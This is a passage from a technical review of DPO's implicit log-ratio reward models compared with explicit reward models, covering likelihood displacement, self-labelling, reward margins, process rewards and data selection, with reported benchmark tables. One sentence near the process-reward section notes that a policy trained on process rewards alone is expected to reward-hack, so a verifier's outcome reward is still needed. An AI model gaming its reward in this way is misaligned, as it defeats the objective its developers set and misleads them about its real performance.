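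They also trained both kinds of reward model from GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate judgements of which response is better and which is safer. As the number of pairs fell, the explicit model moved ahead of the implicit one on both kinds of judgement. This is consistent with Razin and colleagues finding a large gap with 2,000 pairs and Lin and colleagues finding a small one with much larger datasets. But the wording explanation also predicts a wider gap with less data, so the experiment doesn't show which cause is responsible.

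### When the optimal policy prefers the rejected response

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods are equivalent only under a condition that often fails. Write $\delta_\pi = \ln \pi(y^+|x) - \ln \pi(y^-|x)$ for how strongly a policy prefers the chosen response. The optimal RLHF policy satisfies

$$\delta_{\pi^*} = \delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \frac{r^*(x,y^+) - r^*(x,y^-)}{\beta}.$$

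Their condition is that $\delta_{\pi^*}$ is positive for every training pair, meaning the optimal policy is more likely to write the chosen response than the rejected one. It fails when the reference model makes the rejected response so much more likely that the difference in reward cannot compensate. For Llama 3 8B Instruct at β = 0.1, it failed for 45.5% of the pairs in a version of UltraFeedback. The reward term averaged only 0.20, while $\delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$ had a standard deviation of about 47.

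When the condition fails, DPO can produce a policy with $\delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}} < \delta_\pi < 0$. Such a policy has moved towards the chosen response but is still more likely to write the rejected one. In the first section's worked pair, for example, $\delta$ rose from −6 under the reference model to −2 under the tuned model.

The log-ratio ranks all such pairs correctly by definition, because its ranking depends only on whether $\delta$ has risen. In the failure cases, we should therefore expect the policy to write worse responses without any drop in ranking accuracy.

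The claim that DPO and RLHF pursue different objectives in these cases also seems too strong. If the true difference in reward in the worked pair is 0.4, judges prefer the chosen response 60% of the time. DPO's loss on such judgements is lowest at $\delta = -6 + 0.4/0.1 = -2$, the same value as under the optimal RLHF policy. Yang and colleagues disagree because they take DPO's optimum to be an infinitely large $\delta$. That is correct if every recorded judgement of a pair favours the same response, whether or not their condition holds. The condition therefore seems to show when the optimal policy gives the chosen responses a higher probability than the rejected ones, not when the two methods agree.

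Their point about the strength of the training signal is more convincing. The factor $\sigma(-\beta(\delta_\pi - \delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}))$ scales each update and starts at 0.5. For a pair with $\delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}} = -47$, it falls below 0.01 by the time the policy is about to prefer the chosen response.

Yang and colleagues propose Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), which changes DPO's loss to require a larger margin, especially for responses to which the reference model assigns low probability. On the chat benchmark Arena-Hard, CPO won 32.6% of comparisons and DPO won 28.9%. The researchers then deliberately weakened the reference model by training it on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. With these reference models, DPO's length-corrected win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 was 15% to 17%, and CPO's was 24% to 28%. These results support the view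 that DPO's policy depends on the quality of its reference model. Yang and colleagues did not test how accurately either policy's log-ratios rank unseen pairs.

### Why the chosen response can lose reward

DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards in a pair, so the loss can fall while both rewards fall. The next table shows two policies with the same loss on a pair, along with a third response that isn't in the data. The log-ratios are in brackets.

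| Response | Reference model | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0.30 | 0.545 (0.60) | 0.10 (−1.10) |
| Rejected | 0.30 | 0.055 (−1.70) | 0.01 (−3.40) |
| Not in the data | 0.40 | 0.40 (0.00) | 0.89 (0.80) |

The log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses differ by 2.30 under both policies, so the loss is the same for both policies. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this problem likelihood underdetermination. They note that methods which contrast preferred and dispreferred responses often make both less likely.

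The normalisation constraint helps to explain why training so often ends nearer to policy B. From the definition of the log-ratio reward,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big) \le 0.$$

The average log-ratio reward of the reference model's own responses starts at zero and becomes negative as soon as the tuned model differs from the reference model. Developers often train the reference model on the chosen responses first, which makes those responses resemble its typical output. The rewards of the chosen responses are then likely to fall too. This fits the finding by Rafailov and colleagues that the choice of reference model causes the rewards to decline during training.

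Cho, Oh and colleagues say in *Rethinking DPO* that the rejected responses dominate the loss. Halving the probability of the rejected response reduces the loss exactly as much as doubling that of the chosen one. But the model can halve a probability indefinitely, while it cannot double one past 1.

According to Gopalan and colleagues, a 2024 paper by Razin and others showed that even a single training step can make the chosen response less likely, an effect known as likelihood displacement. A calculation with three possible next words shows how this can happen. In the earlier formula for a trainable backbone, the logit of each word $w$ changes in proportion to $\langle U_w, U_{y^+} - U_{y^-}\rangle$. Suppose the unembedding matrix has the row (2, 1) for the chosen word, (2, 0) for the rejected word and (−2, 3) for a third word. The chosen row minus the rejected row is (0, 1), so the chosen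 word's logit rises by 1 unit, the rejected word's by 0 and the third word's by 3.

If the three words start with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the average logit, weighted by those probabilities, rises by 1.8. The log-probability of the chosen word then falls by 0.8 and that of the rejected word by 1.8, while that of the third word rises by 1.2. The margin has grown as intended, but the probability has moved to a word that isn't in the training pair. This happens because the chosen and rejected words have similar rows, and the difference between those rows has little to do with what makes the chosen word likely.

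Displacement makes the policy worse if the responses that gain probability are bad. It does not reduce ranking accuracy on the training pairs, because that depends only on the margin. But policy B's log-ratio ranks the response outside the data above the chosen one, which would be incorrect if the outside response were worse.

The constraint alone doesn't determine which outside responses gain. Two particular responses of normal length have such tiny probabilities that reducing both to zero would add almost nothing to the probability of the rest. Large shifts occur only because training also changes the probabilities of many similar responses.

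The Bradley–Terry loss leaves an explicit model's scores for responses outside the training data equally unconstrained. Even within the training data, it determines the difference between two responses' scores only if a chain of comparisons connects them. If one pair for a prompt compares A with B and another compares C with D, nothing in the data determines whether A should score higher than C. Yang and colleagues need such chains to extend their results from single pairs to the whole policy. The training comparisons don't determine the order of most test pairs, so how either kind of model ranks them depends on the learning dynamics described earlier.

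## What the difference means when the rewards are used in training

In a direct comparison by Lin and colleagues, labels from an explicit reward model produced a better chat policy than labels from an implicit one. This result may not carry over to other uses, which can depend on different properties of the score. Labelling new pairs only requires scores that put the two responses in the right order, but the speed of reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. The log-ratio has a practical advantage for step-by-step credit because it already splits into a reward for every token.

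### Labelling new pairs in iterative DPO

The fixed pairs in basic DPO resemble the policy's own responses less and less as training changes the policy. Iterative DPO collects new pairs in rounds:

1. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt.
2. A reward model scores them.
3. The best and worst responses to each prompt become a new chosen and rejected pair.
4. The policy trains on these pairs with DPO's loss, and the next round starts from the result.

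No human checks the new preference pairs that the reward model labels, so the policy is trained on the reward model's mistakes. The reward model also has to score unfamiliar text, because the policy keeps changing and the prompts usually differ from those in the original preference data.

Lin and colleagues ran two rounds of this procedure with Gemma-2B. They trained an explicit reward model and a DPO model on UltraFeedback, then used either the explicit scores or the DPO model's log-ratios to label responses to a new set of prompts. The table shows the policy's win rate against GPT-4 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval, in per cent, corrected for length.

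| Labels from | Before DPO | After the first DPO run | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit model | 5.88 | 10.09 | 13.56 | 13.86 |
| Implicit model | 5.88 | 10.09 | 11.02 | 11.13 |

The two rounds added 3.8 points with explicit labels and 1.0 with implicit ones. Most of the gain came in the first round in both cases. The result fits the explicit model's higher accuracy on unfamiliar data, but it comes from one small base model and one benchmark.

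### Self-labelling with DPO rewards

A DPO run produces an implicit reward model, which can label data for the next round without further reward training. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called DICE. DICE samples 16 responses to each prompt from the policy, scores them by the policy's log-ratio against the previous policy, and pairs the best with the worst. After training on these pairs, the policy becomes the reference model for the next round.

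It isn't obvious why this should help, since the labels contain no new information about what people prefer. Suppose that DPO has moved the policy from $\pi_0$ to $\pi_1$, which makes the reward $\beta \ln(\pi_1/\pi_0)$. If the new labels follow the Bradley–Terry rule for this reward, and $\pi_1$ is the new reference model, the best policy for the next round is

$$\pi_2(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_1(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} = \frac{\pi_1(y|x)^2}{\pi_0(y|x)}.$$

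Every log-ratio against $\pi_0$ doubles, apart from a constant for each prompt. In this ideal case, self-labelling only moves the policy further in the same direction, as halving β in the first run would have done, and the log-ratio still ranks all responses to a prompt in the same order. Real gains must therefore come from something the calculation leaves out. Chen and colleagues think that much of the benefit comes from training on responses close to those the policy now writes.

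The calculation also suggests that self-labelling will amplify any bias in the first reward. In the first round with Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter DPO model, the chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Chen and colleagues corrected this by subtracting a penalty from the score:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} - \alpha\,|y|,$$

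where $|y|$ is the response's length in characters. They searched for the $\alpha$ that made chosen and rejected responses about equally long on average, and a value of 0.023 reduced the difference to −21 characters. They also mixed the new pairs with pairs from UltraFeedback, the original training data, so that the policy wouldn't rely entirely on its own judgement.

The next table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Before the extra rounds, Zephyr scored 12.7% and the Llama model 18.2%.

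| Further training | Zephyr 7B: round 1 | Zephyr 7B: round 2 | Llama 3 8B: round 1 | Llama 3 8B: round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the original pairs | 13.4 | 5.0 | 20.2 | 21.0 |
| Labels from prompting the policy to grade responses | 15.4 | 14.1 | 20.3 | 21.8 |
| Log-ratio labels (DICE) | 19.0 | 20.7 | 25.1 | 27.6 |

Chen and colleagues chose β for each method by its score on this benchmark, so the absolute figures may be somewhat too high. But DICE also gained 8 points with Zephyr and 17 with Llama on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard. Chen and colleagues saw no further improvement after three rounds.

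Much of the improvement comes from the length penalty. After one round of training only on its own pairs, Zephyr scored 18.9% with the penalty and 13.3% without it. The gain without the penalty was only 0.6 points, similar to the 0.9 points that implicit labels added in Lin and colleagues' first round. If those labels also favoured long responses, length bias could explain part of the implicit model's disadvantage there.

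Chen and colleagues also compared their implicit model's labels with those of explicit models on 500 pairs of the policy's responses. The implicit model agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of the pairs, compared with 62.4% for an explicit model trained from the same base model and data, and 65.6% for another trained on 555,000 pairs. With 500 pairs, each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so the implicit model's lead over the second explicit model could be due to chance.

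The choice of pairs also favours the implicit model. Chen and colleagues took them from DICE's first-round dataset, which pairs the responses that the implicit model scored highest and lowest after the length penalty. These are the comparisons it was most confident about. An explicit model would have picked a different best and worst from the same 16 responses, and might have agreed with GPT-4o more often on those pairs. The test therefore shows that DICE's labels were reasonably good, but not that explicit labels would have been worse.

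The two groups' findings are compatible. DICE improved a DPO policy without any outside judge, but Chen and colleagues didn't train a policy on explicit labels for comparison. Lin and colleagues made that comparison and found that explicit labels worked better. A fair comparison would apply the same length correction to both methods and use each reward model to select its own pairs.

### Reward margins and the speed of reinforcement learning

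In reinforcement learning, a reward model that ranks every response correctly can still be a slow teacher. Suppose a policy gives response A a probability of $p$ and response B a probability of $1-p$. The expected reward is $p\,r_A + (1-p)\,r_B$, and its slope with respect to the difference between the two logits is

$$p(1-p)\,(r_A - r_B).$$

Scores of 0.51 and 0.50 rank two responses the same way as scores of 1 and 0, but they make the slope of the objective one hundredth as large. Researchers call such an objective flat because it gives almost no gradient for training the policy.

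Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, extend this to language models. They measure the variance of the reward over responses sampled from the policy, which equals half the average squared reward margin:

$$\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big].$$

They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is this variance at the start of training, averaged over prompts. Reducing the variance eightfold therefore doubles this lower bound. The proof shows that the higher derivatives are small as well as the initial gradient, so the gradient can't grow quickly once training begins.

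A second theorem covers a simplified policy with a separate logit for each response. It shows that training with a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can take arbitrarily longer to improve the true reward than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. This can happen because accuracy counts all pairs equally and ignores the margin between their rewards. If a reward model clearly separates one good response from the rest, training with it can still improve the policy, even if it orders the rest badly.

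The variance also depends on the policy, so no benchmark score for the reward model alone can measure it. A reward of 1 for the correct answer and 0 for anything else has a variance of 0.19 under a policy that is right a quarter of the time, and 0.0001 under a policy that is right once in 10,000 attempts. The minimum time is about 12 times as long for the second policy.

In their matched comparison of explicit and implicit models, Razin and colleagues measured the average reward margin on each test. They divided it by the standard deviation of the model's rewards on that dataset, because the two kinds of reward have different scales.

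| Training set | Test | Explicit margin | Implicit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | In-distribution | 1.014 | 0.813 |
| UltraFeedback | Token-level shift | 0.976 | 0.763 |
| UltraFeedback | Domain shift | 0.807 | 0.726 |
| RewardMATH | In-distribution | 1.602 | 1.377 |
| RewardMATH | Token-level shift | 1.667 | 1.035 |
| RewardMATH | Domain shift | 0.755 | 0.604 |

The explicit margin was larger in every row. If we apply the first row's ratio to the theorem, the implicit model's variance is about 64% of the explicit model's, and its minimum training time is about 16% longer. This is only a rough guide, because the theorem gives a lower bound and applies to responses from the policy being trained, not pairs from a dataset.

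The normalisation may also exaggerate the difference. The standard deviation of rewards across a dataset includes differences between prompts, which don't affect which response to a given prompt is better. If log-ratio rewards vary more from prompt to prompt, their normalised margin will look smaller even if they separate the responses to each prompt just as well. Dividing by the standard deviation within each prompt would avoid this.

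A wide reward margin helps training only if the reward model ranks the answers correctly. After training on chat, the explicit models had larger margins than the implicit models on mathematics and code but were about 10 points less accurate. Where they rank answers wrongly, the larger margin could make reinforcement learning move faster towards the worse ones. Razin and colleagues did not run reinforcement learning with either kind of model, so the effect of these margins on the trained policy is unknown.

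When a developer uses a log-ratio as the reward for whole responses, and keeps the same reference model and β in the KL penalty, the optimal policy is the DPO model itself, as the first section showed. Reinforcement learning can then at best reproduce a model the developer already has. To gain anything from it, the developer has to use a different penalty or reference model, correct for a bias such as length, or use the rewards of individual tokens.

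### Process rewards from outcome labels

For mathematics and code, developers increasingly use an automatic verifier that checks the final answer. The check is reliable, but every token in a long solution gets the same reward, including those in a mistaken step. A process reward model scores each step separately. Training one usually requires either people to mark each step or a procedure such as Math-Shepherd's, which completes the solution several times from each step and counts how often the final answer is right.

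*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, by Yuan and colleagues, avoids both by using the way a log-ratio splits into tokens. Its training data are solutions with a label $o$, which is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Write $r_t$ for the reward of token $t$, which is β times that token's log-ratio. The sum over all $T$ tokens predicts the label:

$$P(o=1) = \sigma\big(r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T\big).$$

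Training minimises the negative log-probability of the observed labels, so it needs no preference pairs or step labels. Afterwards, the reward for a step is the part of the log-ratio sum that comes from its tokens. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* reports that adding Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve results further. Adding training problems helped, but adding solutions per problem helped more.

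The sum over the first part of a solution has an exact meaning. Write $s$ for a prefix, the text of the solution so far. The normalisation constraint, applied to all the ways of completing $s$, gives

$$\beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(s|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s|x)} = \beta \ln \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x,s)}\Big[e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}\Big].$$

The prefix's score is a kind of average of the model's rewards for the complete solutions that could follow, weighted heavily towards the best ones. Suppose correct solutions have a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, β is 0.05, and the reference model would complete a prefix correctly only 1% of the time. The ordinary average reward is 0.01, but the formula gives 0.77. (A constant for the prompt shifts all these values equally.) So even a perfect implicit model would not measure a prefix's chance of success.

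In practice the rewards for complete responses are far from perfect, because training covers only a few of the possible completions. If a correct four-step solution should have a total reward of 2, the loss is the same whether each step gets 0.5 or an opening phrase that happens to be common in correct solutions gets 2 and the rest gets 0. Other solutions that share some of the steps rule out some ways of dividing the total, but a limited sample leaves many possible.

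PRIME (Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses implicit process rewards during reinforcement learning. As the policy changes, PRIME updates the reward model on the policy's latest solutions, using the verifier's outcome labels. An explicit process model trained on step labels is harder to keep up to date because each update would require new step labels.

Outcome labels are cheaper to collect than step labels, but they don't guarantee accurate step scores. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FreePRM*, also trained a process reward model without true step labels. They derived provisional labels from the outcome and allowed for errors in them. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the faulty step in a mathematical solution, their model scored an F1 of 53.0%, against 31.3% for EurusPRM, an implicit process model from the group behind PRIME. The two models differ in more than the form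 of the reward, so the comparison shows only that outcome labels can support much better step scores than EurusPRM's. According to *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), researchers generally consider reward hacking inevitable when a policy trains on process rewards alone, so the verifier's outcome reward remains necessary.

### Training the score of every prefix

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, trace the weak step scores to a mismatch between training and use. The loss judges only the total for a complete solution, but reinforcement learning then reads off the scores of its parts. Their repair keeps the log-ratio and trains every prefix directly. After $t$ tokens, the score is the average token reward so far,

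$$\bar v(t) = \frac{r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_t}{t}.$$

The loss pushes this score above a margin $m$ at every position if the solution's final answer is correct, and below $-m$ if it is wrong. This lowers the scores of good early steps in failed solutions, but similar steps also occur in successful ones, which raises their scores. Over many samples, a prefix gets a high score if solutions that pass through it tend to succeed. Each token's credit is then the change it makes to the unnormalised sum.

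Gao and colleagues trained the reward models on solutions with tagged steps such as "ASSESS" and "VERIFY". ProcessBench uses a different format, so it tests whether the models' scores remain accurate when the format changes. The table gives average F1 scores in per cent. Q-RM is an explicit token-level reward model.

| Base model | DPO | Implicit process model | Prefix-value model | Q-RM (explicit) |
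|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 27.8 | 25.4 | 39.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4 | 42.2 | 45.6 | 45.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27.5 | 27.9 | 34.0 | 27.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.9 | 30.0 | 38.3 | 37.7 |

The new loss improved the log-ratio model's score by 3 to 14 points over the earlier implicit process model, enough to match or exceed the explicit one. The differences were much smaller when the models only had to pick the best of several complete solutions in the familiar format. With Qwen3 8B, for example, the two implicit models averaged 46.7% and 46.8% accuracy on this task. This supports the diagnosis that the old loss can produce useful total rewards while distributing the credit badly.

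It also shows that a log-ratio doesn't necessarily fail when the format changes, since the repair altered only what the ratio learned to predict. However, one could train a linear head on every prefix with the same loss, and the paper doesn't report that comparison. Without it, the improvement is evidence that the training target helps, but not that the log-ratio is better than a linear head.

The reinforcement learning results matter more for developers. GRPO, a common algorithm, samples several solutions to a problem and compares each outcome with the group's average. Gao and colleagues ran GRPO with the verifier's reward alone, and also with added token rewards from either a DPO model or a prefix-value model. The figures are average accuracies (%) over five mathematics benchmarks.

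| Base model | Verifier only | With DPO token rewards | With prefix-value rewards | PRIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 14.5 | 14.0 | 16.3 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.5 | 34.3 | 36.3 | 34.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.8 | 8.8 | 9.9 | 9.2 |

Adding DPO's token rewards to the verifier didn't raise the average across the four models (15.4%, against 15.5% with the verifier alone). Prefix-value rewards raised it to 16.8%, though almost all of the gain came from the two Qwen models. The table doesn't include an explicit reward model used in the same algorithm. Gao and colleagues tested Q-RM with a different algorithm, so the algorithm, rather than the form of the reward, could explain its lower scores.

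A log-ratio has an advantage here because one pass through each of the tuned and reference models gives a reward for every possible next token, whereas a linear head would have to process each candidate separately. Gao and colleagues used this to train the policy on likely tokens it hadn't sampled as well as those it had. With prefix-value rewards, this raised accuracy by a further 0.1 to 1.4 points.

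However, these single-token rewards are weak evidence of whether the final answer is correct. The group tried 2,500 alternative next tokens at random points in solutions and let the policy complete each one. The correlation between a token's reward and the correctness of the answer was 0.02. A weak correlation is partly unavoidable, because one token rarely decides a long solution and each alternative had only one completion. The group therefore treats the reward as a small, local adjustment and leaves long-term credit to the verifier.

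When the group updated the reward model on all the policy's latest solutions without balancing, its accuracy collapsed towards chance, and the policy did worse than with a reward model that never changed. Easy problems produce mostly correct solutions and hard ones mostly wrong solutions, so the model can predict the label from little more than the problem's difficulty. The group prevented the collapse by giving more weight to the rarer outcome and adjusting the threshold for each problem's success rate.

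### Choosing which pairs to train on

An implicit reward model can also be used to select training data for other models. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) used an existing DPO model to compute the chosen response's reward minus the rejected response's reward for every pair in a dataset. They kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps, reasoning that pairs near the decision boundary produce a larger gradient than easy ones.

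Qi and colleagues select slightly different pairs from those this argument describes, because they rank the gaps by signed value, with the most negative first. If the DPO model disagrees with the recorded label on a quarter of the pairs, the selected tenth will come entirely from that quarter. Some of these pairs will be hard cases that a new model can learn from, and others will be labelling mistakes.

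The selected pairs worked well despite this. The first three result columns in the next table give the RewardBench accuracy of an explicit reward model trained from Gemma 2 2B. The last two give the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate of a DPO policy trained from Llama 3.1 8B. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Reward model: selected 10% | Reward model: random 10% | Reward model: all pairs | Policy: selected 10% | Policy: all pairs |
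|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 | 17.9 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 75.9 | 71.9 | 78.1 | 20.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3 | 70.2 | 73.9 | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 | 19.9 | 18.7 |

Reward models trained on the selected pairs did better than those trained on a random tenth on all four datasets, but worse than those trained on the full dataset on three. The averages don't show a large drop on Skywork, where accuracy on the Reasoning section fell from 83.5% with all the pairs to 61.4% with the selected ones. DPO policies trained on the selected tenth did as well as those trained on the full dataset, or better. Qi and colleagues think the selection helps DPO more because the same kind of reward defines both the difficulty of a pair and the training loss. They did not test whether selecting pairs by an explicit reward model's gaps would work equally well.

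### Memory, training and the reference model

DPO produces an implicit reward model as a by-product, but using it takes more compute and memory than using an explicit one. Scoring a response takes a pass through both the tuned model and the reference model, whereas an explicit model needs only one pass. Qi and colleagues' method therefore requires four passes for each pair of responses. At 2 bytes per parameter, two 8-billion-parameter models occupy about 32 gigabytes of memory, compared with 16 for a single explicit model.

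During reinforcement learning, a DPO reward may not need more models in memory than an explicit reward does. Training with a KL penalty already keeps the policy and the reference model loaded, and adding either an explicit reward model or a DPO model that shares the same reference brings the total to three. For their token rewards, Gao and colleagues used the policy that had written the latest solutions as the reference. This removes the need to keep a separate, older reference model for scoring, and it gave better results than using the original model as the reference (16.7% against 15.2% with Qwen3 0.6B).

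The main extra work in using an explicit model is a separate training run, which a developer can skip by downloading a published model. Published implicit models are less convenient because the right reference model can be hard to identify. Self-labelling avoids this problem because the developer still has the reference model they trained from.

### Protecting the hidden representation

Most fixes so far, including AuxDPO, the prefix-value loss and removing the log-softmax, change the implicit reward model. The explicit model depends on the hidden representation beneath its linear head. Training the whole backbone on a limited set of preference pairs can damage that representation, because any feature that separates the chosen from the rejected responses can lower the loss.

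Rui Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, keep the unembedding matrix alongside the new head and train the backbone on both the Bradley–Terry loss on the head's scores and a text-generation loss on the model's next-token predictions. The text-generation loss discourages the backbone from losing what it had learned about language. They found that this improved accuracy on unfamiliar data and reduced the harm from optimising a policy heavily against the reward model.

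The method trains an explicit reward model to generate text as well, the task that some researchers blame for the implicit model's lower accuracy. The additional loss did not make the rankings worse, which suggests that learning to generate text does not generally interfere with learning to judge it. Keeping a separate head lets the model benefit from the generation task without tying the reward of a response to the probability of its exact words.
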